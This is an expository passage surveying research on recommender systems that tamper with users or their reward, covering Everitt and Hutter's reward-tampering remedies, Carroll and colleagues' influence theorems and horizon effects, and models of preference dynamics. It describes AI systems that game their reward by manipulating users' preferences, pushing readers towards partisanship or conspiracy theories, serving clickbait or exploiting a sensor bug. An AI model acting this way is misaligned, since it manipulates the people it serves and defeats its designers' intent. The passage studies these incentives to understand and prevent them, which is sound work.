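Researchers had already studied systems that interfere with their own reward, which raises the question of whether their remedies work for recommenders. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues give the example of an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent passes a user who corrects it. Two squares on the grid hold the reward settings for rocks and for diamonds, and stepping on one flips its setting between −1 and +1. A standard reinforcement learning agent sets both to +1 and collects everything. Its reward is *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ), where Θₜ is the settings installed at step *t*, while the designers intended a different value, Θ\*. Reward-function tampering means corrupting Θₜ.

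Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that a media recommender does not fit this description. Its reward function is a fixed rule, such as one point per click, that no recommendation alters. The user variable θₜ is a hidden parameter of the transition function, because it helps determine the next record. The intended settings Θ\* also stay fixed whatever the agent does, whereas a user's preferences change with the recommendations. They conclude that user tampering is tampering with transitions.

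The label matters because of three remedies that Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analyse:

- **Time-inconsistency-considering agents** score the predicted future with the reward function in force now, while allowing for the fact that their later actions will follow whatever function is in force then. The only goal they can have for the reward function is to preserve it. In the grid, such an agent avoids both the user and the settings squares and goes on gathering rocks.
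- **Direct-learning agents** treat the intended function Θ\* as an unknown quantity and learn about it from what the user does. In the grid, such an agent visits the user as soon as it can and then gathers diamonds.
- **Counterfactual agents** use the reward function that would have come about under a fixed, safe policy. If the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there, the agent works out that the function would then reward diamonds, and it gathers them.

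The guarantees for all three assume that the hidden intended settings have no direct effect on the state, so the state carries no information about them. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this assumption uninformativeness. For a recommender, it would mean deleting the arrow θₜ → *S*ₜ₊₁. Kasirzadeh and Evans reject this deletion because it would defeat the purpose of reinforcement learning.

In the news app, "count the clicks" is the same function every day, so an agent that scores the future with today's function can still raise its count by turning the reader into a partisan. A counterfactual agent would use the function that the safe policy leads to, but that is also "count the clicks", and the clicks would still come from the reader that its recommendations had changed. A direct-learning agent needs a fixed target to learn about, and the reader's own taste can't serve as one because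 the recommendations change it.

Kasirzadeh and Evans overstate what a recommender would lose without that arrow. The two plans compared in the earlier table, always local news and always commentary, don't depend on the reader's clicks. An app that recorded only what it had shown could try both on many readers, add up the rewards and find that commentary gets a higher total over ten articles. It could no longer tell Alice from Bob, which would be a large commercial loss, but it could still learn to tamper. Removing responses from the record therefore doesn't prevent tampering if the reward still counts them.

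The guarantees also require the reward function to be private, meaning that it cannot directly affect the state. If we treat the reader's taste as the reward function, this assumption fails along with uninformativeness, because taste affects the record. A fourth remedy, the time-inconsistency-ignoring agent, also requires privacy. Kasirzadeh and Evans are more hopeful about this remedy, and their version would replace actual engagement with the engagement that a model of the user predicts.

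### The case for calling it reward tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues classify the same behaviour the other way. They cite Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to collect more likes. If the hypothesis is true and the intended task is to serve useful content, they regard this as present-day algorithms tampering with their reward process, which includes the reward function and whatever supplies its input.

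A mathematical argument supports them, and Kasirzadeh and Evans provide the material for it in an appendix. They consider a designer who wants to reward responses that the state does not record, such as the time a user spends on an article after clicking. To model this, they add a user variable, θᴿ, that governs those responses and that recommendations can also change. Averaging over the user's possible responses makes the expected reward for showing an article a function of the article with θᴿ as its parameters. This is the form *R*(·; Θₜ), with the settings inside the reader's head. In the news app, the setting for commentary starts at 0.2 and the app can push it up to 0.8. The platform, the reader and the best policy are the same whether θᴿ is described as a user variable or as the reward function's parameters. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues acknowledge that reward-function tampering depends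 on which part of the environment one interprets as the reward function, so an ordinary MDP cannot settle the matter.

Carroll and colleagues build this interpretation into their dynamic-reward MDP. It adds a set Θ of parameters to the usual states and actions, and each θ in Θ gives the person a different reward function. The system's actions can move the person from one θ to another. Here the reward function is the person's own standard of what is good, while Kasirzadeh and Evans mean the rule that the platform's engineers wrote. A recommender can change the person's standard without changing the engineers' rule, so each classification is correct for the function it refers to.

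A further possibility fits recommenders better than either, though Kasirzadeh and Evans do not discuss it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues also describe tampering with the *input* to a reward function. Their example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination and stops driving. If the platform uses clicks to measure usefulness, a recommender that gets a reader to click on articles of no use to her has altered the measuring instrument. The rule "one point per click" never changes, but that is no objection to this reading, because the GPS bug also leaves the car's reward function unchanged.

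One remedy for input tampering is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the real situation instead of on the raw observation. It works only if the observations sometimes reveal whether the agent has done the task. A car's other sensors may eventually show that it never arrived, but clicks alone may never show a platform whether an article was useful.

Farquhar and colleagues avoid the choice of label by using the term *delicate state* for any part of the environment that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose. This includes both a user's preferences and the physical implementation of a reward function. In their general diagram, manipulating preferences and tampering with rewards differ by one arrow. Work on reward tampering often assumes that the delicate part has no direct effect on the rest of the state, but a user's preferences plainly do. Farquhar and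 colleagues keep the arrow for this effect and adapt the counterfactual idea to it, so that it covers the user as well as the reward function. They score each recommendation as if the user's preferences had developed under a default policy. This requires someone to be able to simulate how those preferences would have developed.

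## Theorems on horizon length

Causal diagrams leave out the numbers that determine whether changing a user increases total reward, and how many steps that takes. Carroll and colleagues (2024) assign numerical values to the rewards and prove that, under certain conditions, every optimal policy changes the user once the horizon is long enough. They also give an example in which a longer horizon removes the incentive to change the user.

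### Scoring each step by the user of the moment

In Carroll and colleagues' model, the dynamic-reward MDP, each value of θ gives the person a different reward function, so the same recommendation can be worth 10 to someone in one frame of mind and −100 in another. They call θ a cognitive state. It includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what the system does, such as preferences, beliefs or emotions, so it is a version of the user state. The ordinary MDP state *s* is a separate, external state. The transition rule *T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ) gives the joint probability of the next external and cognitive states.

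Someone has to decide which version of the person scores each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding, and the one that fits a recommender trained on clicks is real-time reward, which scores every step by the cognitive state the person is in at that step:

*U* = Σₜ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θₜ), for *t* from 0 to *H* − 1

A click today reflects a reader's current preferences, and a click next month reflects whatever preferences she has by then. A training objective that adds up clicks therefore scores each recommendation by the preferences she has at the time, a rule that designers rarely choose on purpose. This is true whether the algorithm learns from a stored log of interactions or from a simulated user fitted to such a log.

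The match is only approximate. It treats a click as the person's evaluation, which overrates clicks. It also requires that the recommender's record be rich enough to reveal the relevant cognitive state and that people in the same state change in the same way. When these conditions fail, training blends the responses of people in different states, and the objective becomes hard to identify. Carroll and colleagues expect that incentives to influence people would usually remain.

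### Influence compared with doing nothing

To say that a system influenced someone, we need to know how the person would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues assume the system has an action that amounts to doing nothing. The *inaction policy* always takes that action. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over sequences of cognitive states (θ₀, θ₁, …, θ₍H₋₁₎) under the inaction policy. A policy *influences* the person if it produces a different distribution. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person.

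This definition counts side effects, which the instrumental control incentive leaves out. Two readers from the single-decision table show the difference, if a batch of local news counts as doing nothing. For the reader who liked commentary from the start, the best batch makes her partisan, so there is an influence incentive but no instrumental control incentive. The reader who tires of local news ends up the same after the best batch as she would have if the system had done nothing, so there is an instrumental control incentive but no influence incentive.

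Carroll and colleagues prefer the broader definition because successful training changes the person in either case, and because they doubt the common assumption that accidental changes are milder than purposeful ones. But their definition is too broad on its own for the question of user tampering, because a recommender can have an influence incentive without gaining anything from the influence.

The weak point is the inaction policy, since a news feed, unlike a robot, cannot do nothing. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a site that ranks by upvotes would probably show it by default, and they concede that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, a recommender that switched to ordinary news would count as influencing its readers.

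### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues' main example has one external state, two cognitive states and two actions. Bob starts in his natural state. At each step the system can either expose him to conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob scores exposure at −100 and doing nothing at +10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores exposure at +100 and doing nothing at −100. The score of +10 comes from a second example, about a personal trainer, which they describe as mathematically identical.

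| Plan | Total at *H* = 1 | Total at *H* = 2 | Total at *H* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing at every step | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Expose Bob at every step | −100 | 0 | 100 |

With a horizon of one step, exposing Bob earns −100. With two steps, the +100 at the second step cancels the first loss, but doing nothing is still better because it earns 20. With three steps, the best policy is to expose Bob from the start, since the two gains outweigh the one loss. Mixed plans do worse. For example, waiting one step and then exposing him twice earns 10 over three steps.

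For any horizon *H*, constant exposure earns 100*H* − 200 and constant inaction earns 10*H*, so exposure wins from three steps onwards. The result doesn't depend much on the score of 10, since the switch comes at three steps for any inaction score above 0 and below 33. With a discount factor in place of the horizon, exposure wins when γ is above 0.55. (One appendix table in the paper puts Bob's switch at two steps and the personal trainer's at three. The scores support three.)

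The change doesn't have to be one that either version of the person would choose. In another example from the same paper, a person gives inaction 5 points and influence 0 in the original state, and gives inaction 25 and influence 20 in the influenced state. Both versions prefer inaction by 5 points, but the influenced version rates everything 20 points higher. With a horizon of two or more steps, the real-time objective therefore favours influence at every step except the last. A platform would face this situation if some change in its users made them click more on everything.

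### The theorem

Carroll and colleagues generalise from examples like Bob's to a class of models that they call 2-reward. A model belongs to this class if it meets these conditions:

- The person has exactly two possible reward functions, and starts with the original one, θᴬ.
- Every transition is deterministic, so an action in a given situation always has the same result.
- The only way to the other reward function, θᴮ, is a particular influence action in a particular external state *z*, which the system can reach.
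- The change is irreversible.

The theorem also requires the sets of states and actions to be finite. Its main condition concerns averages. Let *r̄*(π, *s*, θ) be the long-run average reward per step that a policy π earns when it starts from external state *s* and cognitive state θ, with each step scored by real-time reward. Let *z*′ be the external state that follows the influence action. Suppose that for some policy π and some ε > 0

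*r̄*(π, *z*′, θᴮ) − max *r̄*(π′, *s*₀, θᴬ) > ε

where *s*₀ is the starting state and the maximum runs over all policies π′ that never change the person. In words, the system can earn a higher average from the changed person than it could ever earn from the original one. Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive for every sufficiently long horizon.

The proof constructs a policy that beats every policy that leaves the person alone. It takes the shortest route to *z*, performs the influence action and then does whatever earns the higher average reward. The route may lose a lot of reward, but it takes a fixed number of steps, so the loss doesn't grow with the horizon. Averaged over all the steps, the loss shrinks towards zero, so the policy's long-run average equals the average after the change. Long-run averages exist here because a deterministic system with finitely many states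 must eventually repeat itself. The policy's lead therefore grows in proportion to the horizon and eventually exceeds any fixed loss.

One step of the published proof needs a small repair, but the conclusion still holds. That step compares the new policy with a finite list of alternatives, and a policy that depends on how much time remains may not be on that list. Such a policy can earn a little more near the end. The extra reward is bounded, because any long path through finitely many states consists of loops, none of which earns more per step than the best average, plus a short remainder.

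This theorem identifies the quantity to look for, the difference between two averages, whereas the path theorem for causal diagrams could show only that some numerical values produce an incentive. Given this theorem, the main thing to establish about real people is the second of the four claims in Russell's argument, that changing users raises reward.

### How long is long enough

The theorem does not give the horizon at which influence becomes optimal, which can be very long. It is roughly the one-off loss of reward from the influence divided by the gain per step. Suppose Bob's change is permanent and, once he is a conspiracy theorist, he scores exposure at 11 instead of 100. The theorem still applies, because the long-run average is higher than the 10 he gives to inaction. However, constant exposure earns 11*H* − 111, which exceeds the 10*H* from inaction only from the 112th step. A recommender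 that plans 30 steps ahead would leave him alone. With discounting, γ would have to be above about 0.991 for constant exposure to be better.

The condition on averages also misses some cases in which influence is optimal. The theorem does not apply to the original Bob example, because doing nothing returns him to his natural state, but the incentive is still present. When the two averages are equal, the theorem does not determine whether influence is optimal, and the answer can depend on the horizon. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which the influenced person yields 1 at every step, while the uninfluenced person yields a tiny first reward and then alternates between 2 and 0. Influence is optimal for every odd horizon and suboptimal for every even one.

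Several of the assumptions are unlike a real platform. In the news app, the record of clicks changes at random, so transitions would not be deterministic even if the reader had only two possible tastes. Deterministic transitions also let the system work out the person's state from its own past actions, so that state is no longer hidden. Real tastes can drift without any recommendation, come in many degrees and fade when exposure stops, and the theorem covers none of these. A noisy or gradual version of the result seems likely to hold when the higher average persists, since the argument about a fixed loss and a growing gain doesn't obviously depend on determinism, but Carroll and colleagues do not prove one.

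The theorem also does not establish that the changed person will yield more reward, or that training would find the optimal policy. It does not apply at any horizon to the reader whose chance of clicking on commentary never rises above 0.45, because local news still gets more clicks.

### Three effects of a longer horizon

Carroll and colleagues argue that a shorter horizon is safer for some kinds of influence but not for others, even though Bob's case suggests that it is always safer. Their reason is that the horizon affects influence in three ways.

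**A short horizon limits which influence is possible.** Teaching someone a difficult idea or shifting a settled taste can take many steps. A system trained on shorter episodes cannot complete the change within one, so the result never appears in its training. This protects users only if the interaction ends when the horizon does. A recommender that looks one step ahead but serves the same reader for a year can still cause a slow change, as the myopic recommender did with its stories about the town council.

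The length of the horizon determines whether a system gains enough from influencing a user to make up for the reward it loses in the process. While it is changing a person, the system spends less time on what the person already likes. Bob's −100 is a loss of this kind, and so are the clicks lost early on, when the news app shows its reader commentary articles that the reader seldom clicks on. The theorem concerns this effect.

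The horizon length determines whether the reward reflects later harm. Their example is clickbait, which wins attention now but makes users disillusioned with the recommendations. In an illustrative case, a trusting reader clicks on 5 articles in a batch of ordinary news and 7 in a batch of clickbait, while a disillusioned reader clicks on 2 and 3 respectively. Clickbait leaves the reader disillusioned for the next batch, and ordinary news restores her trust.

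| Recommender | Choice | Clicks over ten batches |
|---|---|---|
| Looks one batch ahead | Clickbait every time | 34 |
| Looks two batches ahead and replans after each | Ordinary news every time | 50 |
| Plans all ten batches at once | Ordinary news nine times, then clickbait | 52 |

The myopic recommender gets 7 clicks from the first batch and 3 from each of the next nine. It never switches to ordinary news because clickbait always gets more immediate clicks, whichever reader it faces. The recommender that looks two batches ahead compares 5 + 7 = 12 for news followed by clickbait with 7 + 3 = 10 for clickbait twice, and it chooses news. When it replans, it faces a trusting reader and the same comparison, so it chooses news again and never shows the clickbait it had planned. The recommender that plans for exactly ten batches does show clickbait in the last one, because losing the reader's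 trust can no longer reduce its clicks. Carroll and colleagues also find clickbait at the last step in their version.

The last two rows differ in a way that the word "horizon" can hide, since it may mean either the length of the whole interaction or how far ahead a system looks during it. The definition of an influence incentive uses the first meaning. Under a literal reading, there could never be an incentive at a horizon of one, because the definition would compare only the starting state, which no policy can change. The claim that a myopic system has an incentive to influence makes sense only for a system that looks one step ahead and keeps acting.

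According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that lengthening the horizon until a platform has no incentive to use clickbait may give it an incentive to do something else, such as form a habit that takes weeks to establish. Shortening the horizon again would bring back the clickbait.

A single kind of influence can also pass through all three effects. In another of their constructions, the system commits at the first step either to leaving a person alone, for 1 point per step, or to pushing. Pushing loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, with the reward eventually turning negative. The person's state changes only after the second push.

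| Horizon | Total if left alone | Total if pushed | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −10 | Impossible |
| 2 | 2 | −20 | Possible, not optimal |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Possible, not optimal |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | Optimal |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Optimal |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | Possible, not optimal |

A designer who had tested this system at horizons of 5 and 16 would have found it harmless both times. Carroll and colleagues think real cases will seldom switch more often than this, but nobody can infer what happens at one horizon from the result at another without knowing how the rewards develop in between.

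### Is a myopic recommender safe?

Researchers appear to disagree about whether short horizons are a safeguard. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike recommended keeping systems myopic so that they have no incentive to influence people. Everitt and colleagues, and Farquhar and colleagues, gave examples in which such an incentive exists even with a one-step horizon. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what can happen within a step.

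Compare two diagrams in which a recommendation *A* changes the user's opinion θ, and the opinion affects the reward *R*:

- Opinion shifts within the step: *A*ₜ → θ′ₜ → *R*ₜ
- Opinion shifts for the next step only: *A*ₜ → θₜ₊₁ → *R*ₜ₊₁

A myopic recommender maximises only the current step's reward, *R*ₜ. If the user's opinion shifts within that step, a path runs from the decision through the opinion to *R*ₜ, so the path theorem allows an instrumental control incentive. If the opinion shifts only for the next step, every path through it leads to a reward that training ignores, so the theorem rules out the incentive whatever the model's parameter values. The recommendation diagram of Everitt and colleagues is an example of the first case, because its one decision covers a whole series of posts.

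So the protection that myopia offers depends on the size of a step, which the designer chooses. In the news app with its original reader, the myopic recommender shows local news if a step is one article. If a step is a batch of ten articles, chosen in advance and scored by total clicks, it shows commentary, which gets more clicks over ten articles. The reader and the number of articles are the same in both cases, and an engineer could describe both systems as having no long-term objective.

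The two sides also mean different things by an incentive. In the clickbait example, the myopic recommender picks clickbait for the immediate clicks, and the reader becomes disillusioned afterwards. It would make the same choice if her trust stayed intact, so it does not disillusion her in order to get reward. Carroll and colleagues count this as an influence incentive, but it is not tampering. The same is true when a myopic system inherits a Bob who is already a conspiracy theorist. It gets +100 for exposing him to conspiracy theories and −100 for leaving him alone, so it keeps him as he is even though he would recover if it did nothing. If changes to users take effect only after the current step, myopia removes the reason to change people for later gain, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike wanted, though recommendations may still change them.

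A more practical objection is that a recommender may look myopic without being so. Carroll and colleagues report that most deployed recommenders select items one at a time by predicted engagement, without reinforcement learning, but that some of the predicted quantities are long-term. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by the watch time it was predicted to lead to over the whole session. Such a system repeatedly shows the items with the highest predicted long-term score, collects data on what followed, and retrains the predictor on those data.

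Carroll and colleagues observe that this loop is a form of policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Retraining the predictor estimates the long-run value of the current policy (policy evaluation), and showing the items with the highest scores improves on that policy (policy improvement). Alternating the two steps converges to the optimum of the long-horizon problem if the predictions are accurate enough. The paper concludes that the system's effective horizon is the longest horizon among the metrics it predicts.

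The news app example shows how the loop can get there. In this example, the predictor estimates clicks on the next five articles, and the starting policy shows everyone local news, which earns 2.5 clicks. Readers differ in how much they already like commentary, some having come to like it elsewhere, and the app occasionally shows commentary to each kind of reader.

1. In the first round, the data show that one commentary article followed by local news earns more than 2.5 only if the reader already clicks on commentary more than half the time. The app switches to commentary for readers at 0.6 and 0.8.
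2. In the second, a reader at 0.4 who sees one commentary article moves to 0.6, where the app now goes on to show her more of it. Her expected total is 3.4, so the app switches for her too.
3. In the third, the same thing happens to a reader at 0.2. Her first article earns little, but the policy now waiting for her brings the total to 2.8.

After three rounds of retraining, the app shows commentary to everyone, including readers who at first preferred local news. No single round involved a plan to change anyone. Retraining extended the gain from readers who already liked commentary to readers in whom the app could create that taste. The loop would have stalled at the start if no reader had liked commentary, or if the predictor could not have used the record to tell readers apart. Carroll and colleagues add that accurate long-term predictions are hard to obtain, that platforms keep changing,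 and that real systems filter and reorder items to add variety. No one has studied how much these factors reduce the effect.

### Horizons and trust

Since 2024, the planning horizon has also appeared in models of users who come to trust a recommender or stop using it. Some of these models separate the effect of planning ahead from the effect of changing users.

*Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) models users who may leave the platform. Each user belongs to one of several types with fixed tastes, and the system starts out unsure which. Planning ahead matters because a user who leaves brings no further reward. Yet once the system is nearly certain of the user's type, the optimal policy is myopic: it recommends the category that the most likely type prefers. If that category satisfies the user with probability *P* each time, always recommending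 it has a value of *P*/(1 − *P*), which is 4 when *P* is 0.8. Recommendations in this model can reveal a user's tastes but not alter them, so a long horizon changes how the system learns about users without giving it an incentive to change them.

The result is different when trust responds to recommendations. In *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace*, Mollabagher, Gautam and colleagues (2026) model a system that advises building workers to take breaks. A worker follows the advice with a probability equal to his trust in the system. His health losses grow by 20 per cent at each step if he doesn't take a break and shrink by 30 per cent if he does. His trust rises if the system advises a break and his health loss then reaches a personal threshold, or if it gives no such advice and the loss stays below that threshold. Otherwise his trust falls.

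The system's objective weighs health against productivity. In the simulated case, which starts from a health loss of 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1, a break immediately adds a loss of 0.1 from missed work. It reduces the health loss by 0.05 at the next reading and by about 0.06 at the one after. Over two steps, the health benefit of advising a break barely exceeds the loss from missed work, and the larger benefits come later.

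Mollabagher and colleagues compared a planner that looks two steps ahead with a policy learned over episodes of 30 steps by a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run value of each action. They trained a separate network for each of 121 types of worker, who differed in their health threshold and in how sharply their trust moved. For workers whose trust moved little, the two-step planner withheld advice. In one such case, trust and then health declined until the loss was large enough that the planner began to give advice. The long-horizon policy gave advice from the start and built up trust gradually. For a worker whose trust moved twice as sharply, the long-horizon policy did worse than the two-step planner on both trust and health in the early steps but overtook it later.

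This is Bob's pattern of an early loss and a later gain, with a benign result. The long-horizon system builds trust because trusting workers take the breaks it recommends, and the breaks are good for them. If its objective were weighted towards output and it advised workers to skip breaks, it would have the same incentive to build their trust. These results come from simulations that use the researchers' assumed rules for trust, and the researchers leave testing with workers for later.

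Mollabagher and colleagues also found that the two-step planner often performed close to the long-horizon policy and sometimes beat it, even on the long-horizon measure. An optimal long-horizon policy could not do worse on that measure on average. The most likely explanations are imperfect training, a coarse set of actions and noise, since each comparison averaged only 20 simulated runs. Training with a long horizon therefore did not guarantee that the algorithm found the best long-horizon policy, even in a small simulation built for the purpose.

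## Calculations under different models of how users change

Carroll and colleagues' theorem for long horizons assumes that a person who has changed never changes back. Under that assumption, later gains eventually make up for any one-off loss of clicks, provided that each later step brings in a little more. If users change in other ways, later gains may never make up for the loss, or there may be no loss.

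### A break-even calculation

Suppose a recommender loses *c* clicks once by shifting a user and gains *g* clicks at each later step. After *n* later steps, its net gain is *ng* − *c* clicks, which is positive when *n* is greater than *c*/*g*. With a discount factor γ, the later gains add up to *g*γ + *g*γ² + *g*γ³ + … = *g*γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds *c* when γ is above *c*/(*c* + *g*).

If the shift wears off, so that the gain shrinks by a fraction *d* at each step, the gains are *g*, *g*(1 − *d*), *g*(1 − *d*)² and so on, and their total never exceeds *g*/*d*. If *c* is larger than *g*/*d*, the shift is not worthwhile at any horizon.

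Kasirzadeh and Evans describe simulated readers to whom this applies. One of them clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Each right-wing article she is shown pushes her further left, multiplying her chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor. They require the average factor to be above 1 but give no value, so the 1.05 used here is an assumption. Showing her a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 clicks and adds 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 clicks to every left-wing article afterwards. The table also gives the figures for two other readers with starting points from the same paper.

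| Chance of a click, left-wing / right-wing | *c* | *g* | Later steps must exceed | Discount factor must exceed | Fade per step must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.015 | 13.3 | 0.930 | 7.5% |
| 0.4 / 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.9375 | 6.7% |
| 0.5 / 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.025 | 18 | 0.947 | 5.6% |

To shift a reader, the recommender shows her an article she dislikes, and it gives up the fewest clicks by doing this with the mildest partisan. Even fading that is too slow to rule out the shift makes a large difference. If the effect on the 0.4 reader fades by 5% per step, the recommender needs 28 later steps instead of 16, or a discount factor above 0.984, for the shift to be worthwhile.

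Gains also compound when the recommender repeats the push. Kasirzadeh and Evans give each reader 30 articles and cap every click probability at 0.75. With a factor of exactly 1.05 and no fading, the best plan for the 0.4 reader is to show her 12 right-wing articles, then 18 left-wing ones. This earns about 14.1 clicks, compared with 12 from showing her only left-wing articles. A myopic recommender that knew her tastes would never show her a right-wing article.

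The limit of *g*/*d* applies only if the recommender has to give up clicks again to renew the shift. In the conspiracy example, Bob reverts as soon as the system stops influencing him, but influencing him still benefits the recommender because the content that keeps him a conspiracy theorist is also the content he now scores highly.

The sign of *c* matters as much as its size. The right-wing articles move the reader but get few clicks, so only a recommender that plans ahead has an incentive to show them. If she already liked the content that moved her, *c* would be zero or negative, and a myopic recommender would move her too. Published models cover both cases.

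### Fixed tastes and passing boredom

If recommendations cannot alter a user's tastes, the system gains nothing by trying and *g* is zero, but planning ahead can still improve results. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* gives an example with two equally common types of user, who leave the first time a recommendation fails to satisfy them. One category of content satisfies the first type 95% of the time and the second type 10% of the time, while another satisfies them 79% and 81% of the time. The myopic policy picks the category with the higher average satisfaction rate and gets 4.01 satisfying recommendations per user on average. The optimal policy picks the category that suits only the first type and gets 9.55, because those users stay for a long time. The paper also proves that the ratio between the two policies' averages can be arbitrarily large.

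No individual user changes in this example, but the mix of users does because some leave. After one recommendation under the optimal policy, about 90% of the remaining users are of the first type, compared with 49% under the myopic policy. A survey of the platform's users before and after would therefore find a large shift in average taste, even though no one was persuaded. The planner benefits from this shift because it loses the users who are hard to please and keeps the others.

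Boredom changes the user temporarily. In *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020) give each item a satiation level that rises when the user consumes it and decays by a fixed proportion at every step. Enjoyment is the item's base value minus a multiple of that level. They give a general example in which a myopic policy, which always picks the item the user would enjoy most right now, does worse than one that lets the best item rest. Suppose a favourite song scores 7 when fresh, 5 straight after one play, 4 after two plays in a row, and 6 if one other song has come in between. A second song scores 4. Over three plays, total enjoyment is 16 under the myopic policy (7 + 5 + 4) and 17 if the second song is played in the middle (7 + 4 + 6).

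| Plan for three slots | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite every time (myopic) | 7, 5, 4 | 16 |
| Favourite, second song, favourite | 7, 4, 6 | 17 |

The planner gives up 1 point in the middle slot and gains 2 in the last, so it does gain by influencing the user's state. It moves her back towards her ordinary appetite for the song, while the myopic recommender makes her bored, though that is not its aim. By the comparison that Kasirzadeh and Evans use, the planner counts as exploiting user tampering, like the news app that alternated local news with sport.

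Leqi and colleagues prove that when all items have the same base value and satiation dynamics, the myopic policy is optimal and cycles through the items. When items differ, planning helps, but looking very far ahead adds little. Compared with the best plan for *T* steps, planning in separate blocks of *w* steps loses at most a constant times *T*/*w* in total. With blocks of √*T* steps, the average loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. The constant is large when satiation decays slowly.

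### Tastes that feed on themselves

In other models, a user's taste grows stronger when the recommender serves it. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) represents a user's interest in an item as a number μ, where a higher μ makes a click more likely. In the simplest version, each showing changes μ to (1 + *k*)μ + *b*. If *k* is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −*b*/*k* as the item is shown repeatedly. If *k* is positive, interest moves exponentially away from that point, upwards for users who start above it and downwards for those who start below.

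For interests that change partly at random, they define two kinds of *degeneracy*, both for an item that the system shows endlessly. Interest is weakly degenerate if, with probability 1, its distance from the starting point eventually exceeds any given bound. It is strongly degenerate if that distance tends to infinity, so that interest eventually leaves ordinary levels for good. Weak degeneracy requires little more than some chance of a rise at every level above a threshold and some chance of a fall at every level below it. For strong degeneracy, they also assume that the size of each change is limited and that the average change at extreme levels is outwards by at least a fixed amount.

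Weak degeneracy is much milder than it sounds. A noisy taste that always tends back to its usual level can also meet its conditions, because in unlimited time an unlikely run of changes will carry the taste past any bound. Only strong degeneracy describes a user who becomes extreme and stays that way.

Jiang and colleagues simulate a user who is shown 5 out of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. A click adds δ to the user's interest in an item and a failure to click subtracts δ, where δ is drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01 for each item. One recommender, the Oracle, is myopic. It knows the user's present interests exactly and shows the five items with the highest interest. Another, the Optimal Oracle, shows the five items with the largest δ, which Jiang and colleagues describe as maximising long-run engagement. The Optimal Oracle pushed interests to extremes fastest, followed by the Oracle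 and two standard learning algorithms. Random recommendations also pushed interests towards extremes, but slowly.

The Optimal Oracle is not actually optimal, because it ignores whether the user likes an item to begin with. If she starts out disliking it, she mostly doesn't click, and each time she doesn't, her interest falls further. In the simulation, this recommender drove some interests up and others down, and a user does not click on items she has come to loathe. Jiang and colleagues also claim that interest in every item diverges, but their condition for strong degeneracy fails when δ is negative. A click then lowers interest and not clicking raises it, so interest fluctuates around the middle.

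A recommender that maximised clicks would choose items that the user already likes and whose appeal grows with each click. Strengthening those tastes would gain it little in the long run, because click probabilities cannot exceed 1 and the myopic Oracle also ends up with a handful of items that the user nearly always clicks on. Both recommenders change the user's tastes, but the one that plans does so sooner.

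Jiang and colleagues find that adding new items slows the process, since interest in an item cannot change without limit if the item appears only a limited number of times. When the pool of items grew with the square root of time, random recommendation and one of the learning algorithms stopped pushing interests towards extremes. The other learning algorithm stopped only when the pool grew in proportion to time, and neither Oracle did at any growth rate they tried.

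Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, make the pull depend on how much the user already likes what she sees. Like Carroll and colleagues in 2022, they represent her preferences *p* and each item *q* as lists of numbers, here scaled to length 1, so her affinity for an item, *p*·*q*, lies between −1 and 1. After she consumes the item, her preferences become

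*p* + η(*p*·*q*)*q*, rescaled to length 1,

where η sets how impressionable she is. She moves towards an item she likes and away from one she dislikes, and the stronger the feeling, the larger the move. Psychologists know this pattern as biased assimilation.

Dean and Morgenstern prove that when the recommender shows a user the same item *q* repeatedly, her preferences *p* converge to *q* if she liked it at first and to −*q* if she disliked it. For a constant η, each showing divides the tangent of the angle between *p* and *q* by 1 + η. With η = 0.1, an initial affinity of 0.5 rises to 0.83 after 10 showings and 0.97 after 20.

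This makes high engagement very easy to achieve. Dean and Morgenstern measure *regret*, the total shortfall from an affinity of 1 at every step, and prove that it stays below a constant for any item the user likes at the start. In the example, regret is about 4.5 over an unlimited number of steps. For an item with a starting affinity of 0.87, it is about 0.85. A myopic recommender that always shows the closest item therefore achieves a total affinity within a constant of the best any planner could achieve.

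The recommender would also show her the same item if her preferences could not change. So by the test of comparing with a world where users cannot change, it is not tampering, even though her tastes end up matching a single item in the catalogue. When many users share few items, their tastes cluster around those items, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. Any harm is entirely a by-product of showing people what they like.

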